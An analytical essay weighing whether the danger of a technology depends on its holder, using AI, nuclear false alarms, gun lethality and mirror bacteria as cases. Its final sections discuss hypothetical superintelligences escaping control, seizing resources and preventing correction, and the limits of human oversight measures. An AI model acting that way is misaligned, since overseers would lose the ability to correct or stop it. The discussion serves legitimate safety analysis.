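# Does it matter who holds a dangerous technology, and does refusing to build it hand the future to others?

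## The two arguments and the premises they rest on

Some technologies can kill people in very large numbers or give whoever has them power over everyone else. Nuclear and biological weapons are familiar examples, and many researchers now put advanced artificial intelligence in the same class. The people who build these technologies mostly know this, and they tend to defend their work with two arguments. The first is that the danger depends on who has the technology, so a weapon or an AI system is much less of a threat in responsible hands than in a tyrant's. The second is that refusing to build it would only leave it to someone worse. Opponents reply that some capabilities are harmful whoever has them, so building them first would not protect anyone.

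In AI, people with a lot of influence over the technology now make both arguments. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is mostly about how AI could go badly wrong, but near the end he explains why he thinks nobody can stop the work: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Anthropic has used the same reasoning to explain why it exists, in a passage that Frazier (2026) quotes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, careful laboratories should be at the front of the field and should not "cede that ground" to less careful ones.

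Governments argue this way about each other. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). A week later he made the other argument to a House committee: "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this" (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

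Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is warier of the idea of a right holder. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he wrote on his blog that AI has a "ring of power" dynamic. In Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, a magic ring gives its bearer power over others and corrupts even those who mean well. Altman likened the ring to the ambition of "being the one to control AGI", according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) His remedy was "for no one to have the ring", as quoted in The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

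Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the opposing view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that it doesn't matter who builds an AI far more intelligent than people, because nobody knows how to control one.

### The terms

A *holder* is a person, company or state that can decide how to use a technology. Inventors often aren't holders, or don't stay holders for long. For example, a physicist who designs a bomb may have no say in where it is dropped.

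*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) applied the word to systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Amodei prefers "powerful AI" and sets a somewhat lower threshold, a system smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields. Such a system could work alone for days or weeks and run in millions of copies, at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. An argument about one kind of system may not apply to the other. The Trump administration, however, uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. When Bessent speaks of a "superintelligence" dialogue with Beijing, as in the speech that *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers, he does not mean only AI that far exceeds the best humans.

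*Alignment* is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Some people use the word more broadly. Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) uses it to mean a robust guarantee that AI systems will act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, whose algorithms track users' short-term preferences very well and exploit them to keep users scrolling. The narrower meaning is more useful for this dispute because it separates the problem of making a system do what its developers intend from the problem of who holds it. The better an AI system is aligned with a dictator's aims, the better it would serve him, so progress on alignment makes it matter more who holds the system.

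The developers themselves say that progress is incomplete. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the same week that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Axios reported both remarks.

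*Loss of control* is a state in which no human can correct or stop an AI system. TechRadar's *We can't get it back* describes a podcast interview in which Altman distinguished it from another disaster. In the first, people cede the future to systems far more capable than they are and cannot recover it. In the second, one person, company or country becomes much too powerful. By definition, nobody holds the technology after a loss of control, whereas the second disaster is that someone does.

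OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, warns that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. One can imagine a system that does what its developers wanted by means none of them can follow, and that runs so much of the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Both sides in the dispute often rely on counterfactuals. A developer who says that its work has made AI safer is comparing the actual world with one in which it stayed out, which no one has observed. The result depends heavily on who one assumes would have taken the developer's place. Almost any developer looks like a benefactor if one assumes reckless competitors would have, but the same developer looks like the source of the danger if one assumes no one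 would have.

### The defence, step by step

In ordinary speech the two arguments run together. Written out as one defence of taking part, they come to this:

1. The harm that the technology does depends on who holds it.
2. The intended holder will keep control of it.
3. If this developer refuses, someone else will build it anyway, and about as soon.
4. Taking part improves the outcome more than it worsens the race.
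5. No third course does better than taking part.
6. So refusing is a choice with victims: some people will come to harm whom taking part would have spared.

Premises 1 and 2 express the idea that the danger depends on who holds the technology, and premises 3, 4 and 5 express the idea that refusing to build it hands it to someone worse. The conclusion follows only from all five together, as removing them one at a time shows.

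If premise 1 is false, the technology does the same damage no matter who holds it. The same number of people then die whether a careful developer takes part or refuses and a careless one takes its place, so refusing leaves nobody worse off.

Premise 2 is separate from premise 1, though it is easy to overlook because it sounds like part of it. A laboratory with excellent intentions can still lose its work to thieves or to its own government, and an AI system might escape everyone's control. In that last case, premise 1 could still be true, since it would matter a great deal who held the technology if anyone did, but it would be of no use because nobody would hold it.

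Premise 3 needs its clause about time. If nobody else would build the technology, refusal keeps it out of the world, and no worse holder can get it. If a rival would build it ten years later, refusal gives other people ten years to learn how to control it. The words "nearly as fast" therefore matter a good deal in Amodei's sentence. A developer might still say that refusal harms sick people, who would go without medicines that AI could have found. That is a different argument, based on the technology's benefits, and it would apply even if no rival existed. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, joined the two arguments when it denied that stopping AGI forever was "possible or desirable", though a reader can accept either claim without the other.

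Premise 4 depends on how two effects of a careful developer's decision to build the technology compare. The developer may do safety research that others then use, or take customers from someone careless. But it also brings new money and discoveries into the contest, and its rivals may hurry because of it. The premise also assumes that the developer would displace someone worse, which every company is free to believe about the others. According to Frazier, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. He may have been right. For premise 4 to hold, a company only has to be more careful than whoever it displaces, but it is badly placed to judge whether it is.

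Premise 5 is needed because people can refuse in more than one way. A developer can leave quietly, leave and campaign for a law, or offer to stop if rivals stop too. Showing that building is better than leaving quietly does not show that it is better than the other two options. If one of those would do more good than building, a developer who chooses it wrongs nobody by refusing.

A defence that needs five premises is weaker than it sounds if each is merely plausible. If someone gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, and gives each later premise 80% assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% for each premise, it is about 59%. These figures are only illustrative, and a defender could fairly answer that a one-in-three chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth acting on. But the defender then has to say what taking part does in the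 other two-thirds of cases, where it might do nothing or might make the catastrophe more likely. A critic who refutes one premise shows that this defence of building fails, but not that building is wrong.

### Where the two sides disagree

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute premise 2. If they are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, it makes no difference whether good or bad people build it, and the other premises hardly matter. Bessent takes premise 2 for granted in his sentence about good guys and bad guys. Amodei does not. He describes training AI systems as "more an art than a science" and calls misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability, though he denies that it is inevitable. He also lists the danger from an AI system's own aims separately from the danger that a dictator or a company will use AI to seize power. Premise 1 fits the second danger far better than the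 first.

The ring comparison raises another objection to premise 1, which usually assumes that the technology would be safe in some holder's hands. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this without assuming that AI itself is evil. It argues that if one organisation controls AI, everyone else lives "at their sufferance", which is bad for them even while the organisation treats them well. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, draw the practical conclusion that a future with widely distributed power would be safer.

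This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a single master. It answers Amodei's worry about terrorists less well, because they gain from wide distribution too. It also depends on premise 2, as Altman seemed to recognise in 2025, when he put solving alignment first and spreading superintelligence widely second.

Premise 4 has critics inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on the day of Bessent's remarks that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI towards systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but believed that Anthropic was trying its best. The two colleagues took much the same view of the technology but disagreed about whether being there helped, which suggests that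 people's estimates of the risk don't determine whether they accept premise 4.

Against premise 5, some of the developers have spent years proposing options other than building or walking away. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that the leading projects could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could, among other things, slow the most advanced development when necessary. By September 2026 even Amodei was calling on the companies to slow down (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A company can keep building while nobody takes up its proposals without being inconsistent, but it can't then say that building and walking away are the only options.

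### Who "we" are

Much of the confusion comes from the word "we". It can mean a scientist, a company or a state, and a premise that is true of one can be false of another.

Amodei makes two claims in consecutive sentences. The first is that if one company does not build the technology, others will do so "nearly as fast". The second is that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. The two claims need separate evidence. For the first, it is enough to show that several firms can raise the money, buy the chips and hire the people. The second depends on what a handful of governments would do and what they could manage without help. Amodei thinks that withholding chips and chip-making equipment could slow the autocracies by a few years, which democracies could use to build more carefully. If so, under some policies the autocracies would not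 be "nearly as fast".

Bessent's own evidence complicates his case in a similar way. He told the House committee that Chinese developers distil American models, meaning that they train their own systems on the models' outputs, and he called "distillation" a polite word for stealing. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that US agencies have accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) in this way. It is hard to tell from outside how much of China's progress depends on distillation. To the extent that it does, an American pause would slow China too, whether or not China chose to pause.

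For a single scientist, premise 3 is usually true but rather uninteresting. When Coxon left, Anthropic could presumably find someone else to do the work. But this also weakens premise 4, because a researcher who is easy to replace may change very little by staying. Coxon could also say publicly why he was leaving, which is a modest third option.

A company has more options, since it can publish its safety methods, press for regulation or propose common limits, but it cannot bind its competitors. A state can bind every company in its territory and negotiate with the other states that worry it. Bessent said in September that America could not pause because China would not. Two months later he was describing a dialogue with China on testing advanced models before release, and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI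 cooperation and competition*. None of this is a pause, but it does mean that premise 5 is hardest to defend when the speaker is a government, and that a company which says "we can't stop, because China won't" is talking about someone else's decision.

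## Separating the effect of the user from the effect of the tool

According to premise 1, the harm a technology does depends on who holds it. People who believe this often base it on the broader *value-neutrality thesis*, the claim that tools are neither good nor bad in themselves and that we can judge only their uses. For example, the same rope can moor a boat or hang a man. Most people find the thesis obvious, which may be why few philosophers have defended it at length. The philosopher Heyndels names Joseph Pitt as the one clear exception.

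Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, defines a value as a person's endorsement of some state of affairs, strong enough to move that person to act. A bridge can't endorse anything, and its blueprints show lengths, loads and materials, so Pitt challenges his opponents to point to where the values are. It is also hard to say whose values the engineers would have put into the bridge, because many people make decisions about any large structure, for different reasons. Pitt concludes that talk of values in technology is really talk about people, and that we would do better to discuss the people directly.

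Even if Pitt is right about all of this, premise 1 doesn't follow, because his argument concerns whether objects have values and premise 1 concerns what they cause. A vial of smallpox virus has no values, yet if it breaks, the virus can spread through a city whatever the person who dropped it intended. Nor does premise 1 fail if Pitt is wrong. A thumbscrew in a museum hurts nobody, even though its makers designed it for torture and it is about as value-laden as an object can be.

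The thesis that technology is neutral appeals to inventors because it seems to absolve them of responsibility for the harm their inventions do, according to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Critics answer that a tool can influence what happens even if its users make all the choices. Guns make certain kinds of killing much more likely, and an autonomous weapon can kill without anyone pulling the trigger.

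The best-known reply to the thesis, Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), predates Pitt's defence of it. Winner challenged the view that the social or economic system around a technology matters, but the technology itself doesn't. He granted that this view has "an obvious wisdom", because it makes people look beyond the machines themselves, but described two ways machines can still be political. One is that a design can settle a dispute in someone's favour. His example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built to keep out buses, and so the poor and black New Yorkers who rode them. The story is doubtful, and a 1999 article by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, which Pitt cites, treated it as an urban legend.

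Winner's other claim matters more here, and it doesn't depend on the Moses example. He argued that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. The atom bomb is so lethal that any state which has one must put it under a centralised and rigidly hierarchical chain of command. In the United States, for example, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, without a vote in Congress. If Winner is right, even a democracy that builds the bomb to keep it from a dictator has to make part of its own government autocratic. This is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "in democratic hands", but it doesn't make all holders equal. Britain's arsenal and North Korea's both need strict command, yet hardly anyone is indifferent between them.

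Pope Leo XIV also wrote in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI is not a morally neutral tool and that its design matters as well as its use, according to the Catholic Herald's *Pope invokes justice to combat ‘anti-human vision’ in AI encyclical* (2026). Yet he worries about who holds it too. He warned that a more moral AI is not enough if its morality is "determined by a few", and that AI tends to amplify the power of people who already have economic power. These views are consistent, because if designers can build their own moral views into a system that millions of people use, it matters a great deal who the designers are. Denying that technology is neutral is therefore compatible with premise 1, and accepting neutrality doesn't commit anyone to that premise.

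Two comparisons can help us estimate how much of a given harm comes from the tool and how much from the person using it, which the philosophical dispute does not settle. The *tool test* keeps the user fixed and changes the tool. If the harm changes, some of it came from the tool. The *holder test* keeps the tool fixed and gives it to someone well-meaning and competent. Harm that would then not happen is *holder-dependent*, and harm that would remain likely is *holder-independent*. The more of a technology's danger is holder-independent, the weaker premise 1 becomes.

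### Changing the tool: knives, guns and bullets

Criminologists have tried to separate the effect of the weapon from that of the attacker by studying assaults, where people attack each other for similar reasons with different weapons. In 1968 Franklin Zimring compared gun and knife attacks that the Chicago police had recorded over the previous few years. About one in eight gun attacks killed the victim, compared with roughly one in forty knife attacks, so guns were about five times as deadly. Zimring argued that this was not simply because people determined to kill chose guns. Most of the attacks grew out of quarrels between similar sorts of people, whichever weapon they used, and many attackers had no settled intention to kill, so more of the victims would have lived if a knife had been the nearest weapon.

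He tightened the comparison in 1972 by looking only at shootings. An attacker's choice between a larger and a smaller pistol should reveal much less about what he wanted than his choice between a gun and a knife. Deaths still rose with the calibre of the gun (roughly, the width of its bullet).

Anthony Braga and Philip Cook repeated this work with better data from Boston and summarised it in *Guns Do Kill People* (The Regulatory Review, 2018). They took all 221 gun homicides that the police recorded from 2010 to 2014 and a random sample of 300 of the 1,012 shootings in which the victim survived. Removing a few unsuitable cases left 511 victims, and the police had identified the calibre for 367 of them. Braga and Cook sorted the guns by calibre into small (such as a .22), medium (such as a 9 mm) and large (such as a .45).

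The odds of death were 2.3 times as high in medium-calibre shootings as in small-calibre ones, and 4.5 times as high in large-calibre shootings. Odds are the ratio of deaths to survivals, so this doesn't mean that victims of the large guns were 4.5 times as likely to die. Braga and Cook used their statistical model to run a simulation, and estimated that gun homicides would have been 39.5% lower if every attacker had fired a small-calibre gun and everything else had stayed the same.

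Larger guns might kill more often partly or wholly because determined or skilful killers prefer them. Braga and Cook checked whether attackers with larger guns fired more shots, hit their victims more often or aimed for the head, as such killers would be expected to. They found no reliable link between calibre and any of these, or between calibre and the circumstances of the attack. Large-calibre victims had more head and neck wounds in the estimates, but chance could explain the difference in a sample of this size. The true effect may be somewhat smaller than 39.5%, because a moderate link could go undetected in a few hundred cases and nobody can measure determination directly. But it could be zero only if attackers with large guns were much more intent on killing and yet shot in almost exactly the same way as everyone else.

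The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2018), mocked the study for its "shocking conclusion" that larger calibres are deadlier than smaller ones. It treated the finding as obvious, but the finding counts against the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". If the same attackers kill more people with bigger bullets, the slogan leaves out a good part of why people die.

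Experts disagree much more about what attackers would do without guns. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked specialists in gun policy what share of the gun homicides prevented by a law would happen anyway by other means. The median answer was 90% among those who favoured permissive laws and 20% among those who favoured strict ones. Zimring's figures fit the lower answer. If every gun attacker in Chicago had used a knife and killed at the usual rate for knives, about a fifth of the deaths would still have occurred. Attackers who are set on killing would presumably kill more often than that with a knife, so the true figure is probably higher, but 90% is hard to reconcile with a fivefold difference in lethality.

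This evidence counts heavily against the idea that the tool makes no difference, but it hardly affects premise 1. Everyone who fired a gun in the Boston data was committing a crime with it. Accidents aside, a well-meaning and competent owner of the same gun shoots nobody, so the harm depends on the holder, even though the choice of gun determines whether many of the victims live. If anything, the gun research helps the case for premise 1, because it suggests that a more powerful tool multiplies the damage a bad holder can do, which makes it more important to keep the tool away from him. Testing whether premise 1 is true of a technology requires comparing different holders of that same technology.

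### Changing the holder: nuclear false alarms

Imagine nuclear weapons in the hands of a government that has no wish to start a war. What could still go wrong?

Much went wrong on both sides during the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president, before officers checked the satellites and radars and found no attack. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

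As far as anyone knows, nobody in either chain of command wanted a war on those days. Comparing the incidents is a rough test of whether the holder matters, because the two governments had very little in common while their weapons and warning systems were broadly similar. The same kind of thing went wrong for both.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of accidents against the American nuclear record. According to the first, an organisation can run a dangerous technology almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, train people constantly and duplicate the important equipment. According to the second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, small failures in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly will sooner or later combine in ways that nobody foresaw. There had been no accidental war and no accidental nuclear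 explosion, which seemed to count against Perrow's theory, but Sagan found so many close calls that he mostly agreed with Perrow.

One false alarm happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which spread to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault made the wrong alarm ring, and pilots who believed that war had begun ran to interceptors carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

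Sagan also argued that safety measures can create dangers of their own. The Air Force used to keep a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a cable had failed. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion. But if the plane had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

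Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, estimated in 2008 that the chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war was between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled the chance of American or Russian false alarms leading to nuclear war, and their estimates ran from small fractions of 1% to several per cent a year. If the yearly chance is *p* and stays the same, the chance of at least one war in fifty years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is about 1% for a yearly chance of 0.02%, 22% for 0.5%, and 92% for 5%.

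The highest of these estimates is hard to believe, because at a steady 5% a year the world would have had only about a 3% chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without such a war. But avoiding one would be unsurprising at either 0.5% or 0.02% a year, so the historical record is consistent with a very wide range of estimates. Most of the inputs to these models, such as how likely a leader is to believe a false alarm, are educated guesses.

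Nuclear weapons therefore get a mixed result on the holder test. The risk of deliberate attack depends on who holds them, and in 1944 there was good reason to prefer that the United States have the bomb rather than Germany. Much of the danger of accidental war would remain under almost any government, but the holder still makes some difference. Petrov's judgement mattered, and a competent holder can keep fewer missiles ready to fire within minutes or refuse to launch on a warning alone. The risk of accidental war also depends on how many holders there are, because a false alarm is dangerous only if another country could be attacking. Between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, no American officer could have mistaken a computer fault for a Soviet nuclear strike.

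### Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium could do harm without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. In a mirror organism, both would be reversed. No such organism exists, and evolution could not produce one from ordinary life because it would have to reverse every molecule at once. Some scientists hoped to make one in a laboratory.

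In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, explains that immune systems depend on molecules fitting together by shape. When an ordinary bacterium invades the body, enzymes cut up its proteins and immune cells display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies against it. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. The researchers fear that mirror bacteria would multiply instead. This might happen in many species of animals and plants, because nearly all life shares the chemistry that would make it vulnerable.

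Mirror bacteria would also be immune to the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Antibiotics are handed too, and the simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* indicate that existing drugs would bind less well to mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

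Even a laboratory with the best intentions could let such a bacterium escape. Its scientists could make the cells depend on a substance that does not occur in nature, so that they would die outside, but evolution or human error could undo that safeguard. Adding more safeguards of the same sort would make an escape less likely but not impossible. The scientists could also work behind airlocks, but even high-containment laboratories occasionally have accidents. After an escape, the scientists' motives would make no difference. Doctors might treat some patients with mirror antibiotics, and farmers might plant resistant crops, but nobody could protect every forest and ocean while the bacteria spread and evolved.

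The well-meaning scientists in this thought experiment are real people. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass recall that they began working towards a mirror cell in about 2018. They call themselves passionate defenders of scientific freedom, but they now want this work to end. The *Science* group as a whole concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It thought few benefits would be lost. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, and the group asked for no new limits on most of that research.

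### Who disagreed, and about what

Some critics doubt that mirror organisms would be so dangerous. Uzoigwe (2025), in *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, expects them to suffer "almost insuperable disadvantages", partly because the ordinary microbes already living in a host would outcompete them. The immune system may also do better against them than the *Science* group feared. The anthrax bacterium has a coat of mirror-form amino acids, and a vaccine containing them produced antibodies, according to *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*. But immune responses that depend on cutting up proteins would probably still fail, and relying on the remaining ones for survival is "likely not ideal".

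Others object to the timing of restrictions. Ting Zhu makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in Hangzhou, and his group needed nearly four years to produce one fragment of a mirror protein. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) wrote that a mirror organism is far beyond present science and that limits on basic research would be premature. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, agreed that the risks deserve thought but said that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. Zhu proposed that regulators could wait until someone builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He argued that they would still have time to act because a mirror version would be much harder to build.

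That checkpoint may be closer than it looked in 2025. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says that earlier in 2026, University of Minnesota researchers reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that can copy its own genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It is not a mirror cell, or even alive in the usual sense. But the gap between it and what Zhu described is how long and how independently such a cell can keep going.

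These objections barely change the result of the holder test. Uzoigwe doubts that mirror bacteria would thrive, whoever holds them. Zhu thinks that banning the creation of dangerous organisms "should be uncontroversial" but disputes how early the limits should start. Premise 1 would need mirror bacteria to be safe or deadly depending on who holds them, and neither critic argues that.

Official bodies have mostly taken the warning seriously, though their recommendations differ. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Mirror Life* of 9 March 2026, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low. It put the technology at least a decade away and wanted governments to agree on red lines well before then. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. Researchers,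 funders and policymakers have also signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, as some signatories explain in Think Global Health.

The firmest step so far is the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, which bars federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous. A footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. Stopping privately funded work as well would take further legislation. Britain's main public research funder has taken the weaker step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a record of a workshop, lists open technical questions, such as which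 instruments could detect mirror molecules or cells.

As of October 2026 there was no binding global ban, and scientists had not agreed on which research to restrict, because the work that might one day lead to a mirror cell also leads to useful drugs. But none of these bodies proposed that a responsible country should make mirror bacteria first to keep them out of worse hands, and the American policy applies to America's own scientists.

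### How each test can mislead

The tool test works only if the user behaves the same way when the tool changes, and people don't always. Someone carrying a gun may pick a fight he would otherwise have avoided, or his victim may give in without a struggle. Braga and Cook's simulation leaves out both possibilities because it starts from shootings that took place. The tool's apparent effect also depends on which substitute it is compared with. A large pistol looks very dangerous compared with a small one, and more so compared with a knife. A technology with no close substitute may have no sensible comparison.

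A defender of premise 1 can evade the holder test by saying after every accident that the holder was not competent after all. If competence means never making a serious mistake, no accident will ever count as holder-independent, and the premise becomes true by definition and useless for making decisions. The remedy is to set the standard of competence in advance, based on existing organisations. The officers who saw what looked like a Soviet attack on their screens in 1979 worked for one of the best-funded and most highly trained organisations in the world, and it would be unwise to assume that the next holder of a dangerous technology will do much better.

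A simple pass-or-fail test can mislead in the other direction. Suppose that a technology has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe with a careful holder and a 3% chance with a careless one. Over thirty years, the risk is about 26% with the careful holder and 60% with the careless one. Much of the danger remains whoever holds the technology, since a 26% chance of catastrophe is still terrible. Yet moving it from careless hands to careful ones would cut the risk by more than half. Someone who is sure that the technology will exist anyway should care most about that difference, while someone who could still prevent it from existing should care about the 26% risk that remains even with a careful holder.

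For a technology nobody has built, the holder test is a thought experiment. The case against mirror bacteria rests on extrapolation from known chemistry, and creating them to check it would risk the harm it warns about. *Microbial Primer* suggests that biologists could get some indirect evidence by feeding mirror nutrients to ordinary bacteria and seeing how well they grow. Because the mismatch between mirror life and ordinary life works the same way in both directions, the results would help show whether mirror bacteria could find enough to eat in the wild, but not what they would do inside an animal.

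## Whether anyone could control superhuman AI

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the only way to test whether the holder matters is a thought experiment. Suppose the most careful and well-meaning laboratory in the world builds the first one. If its staff can direct the system, correct it and switch it off, it matters a great deal that they built it and not someone worse. If they can't, their good intentions won't help, and the harm that follows won't depend on who built the system.

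### The argument that the builder makes no difference

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that no laboratory could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out the qualification about today's methods, but their argument depends on it. Their institute, MIRI, gives a shorter version of the case in *The Problem* (2024).

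AI progress won't stop at the human level. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch, without studying any human games, and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can build larger artificial brains by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. AI systems that redesign themselves could quickly extend their lead over humans.

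A system this capable would also behave as though it had goals. Developers want AI that can finish long, difficult tasks, and their training rewards systems that keep finding ways around obstacles until the task is done.

Those goals would probably be the wrong ones, because developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its goals into it. Many different goals could produce the same behaviour. The book compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but supply almost no energy.

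A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal even if it had no hostility to people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials and no interference, and people use those resources and might interfere. There would also be no second attempt. When a bridge collapses, engineers normally learn from the failure and build a better one, but a superintelligence that had escaped control could stop anyone from correcting it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) finds this belief in irreversibility throughout Yudkowsky and Soares's school of thought.

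The argument that no one could control superhuman AI does not depend on the builder's character. When Aaron Scher of MIRI made the case on television in November 2026, he blamed "our current methods and our current understanding", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). A laboratory would have the same methods whether the people running it were kind or cruel.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the inference that the goals would be wrong enough to kill everyone. The comparison with evolution shows that a training process can produce aims that don't match its original target. But developers, unlike evolution, can examine what they have made and change the training when something looks wrong. People disagree about whether developers can do this well enough with a system cleverer than they are, and before it can resist.

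### Losing control of a system with the right goals

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, argues that the builder would lose control even if the goals were right. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) sets five conditions for meaningful human control:

- People can understand what the system is doing.
- They can change its goals.
- They can set limits on its behaviour.
- They can override its decisions.
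- They can shut it down in an emergency.

The conditions depend on each other. An off switch, for example, is of little use to people who don't understand the system well enough to know when to press it.

Aguirre gives three reasons why nobody could meet these conditions with a superintelligence. First, control sets people against the system, and they would lose to something faster and better at strategy. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would be too fast and complex for people to supervise meaningfully. Third, he expects competition to weaken whatever controls are possible, because companies in a race have good commercial reasons to hand over more decisions to AI and take less care.

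He illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. A meeting that lasted an hour for the chief executive would last more than two days for the company. Even loyal employees could not wait that long for every decision, so they would start deciding things themselves and sending up summaries. The chief executive would formally remain in charge, but would be approving things that nobody at that speed could check.

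Aguirre concludes that advanced AI would absorb power from its owners instead of giving them power as a tool does. In his view, the race would decide only "who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world". If he is right, Bessent was mistaken to say that it matters whether the good guys or the bad guys have the technology, because neither would have it for long.

His first reason adds little to Yudkowsky and Soares's case, since people and the system would be adversaries only if their goals conflicted. The argument from speed is newer, but it has a partial answer, which is that people can control something without approving its every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists other means, such as narrow permissions, automated monitoring and response plans tested in advance. Shareholders control companies in a somewhat similar way, without following the daily work.

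But the same paper points out that these methods work only if people have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a practical way to stop the system. An organisation may keep the authority to shut down an AI system but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. A conscientious holder might find shutting it down harder than a callous one would, because if hospitals depended on the system, the people who cared most about the patients would have the most reason to leave it running.

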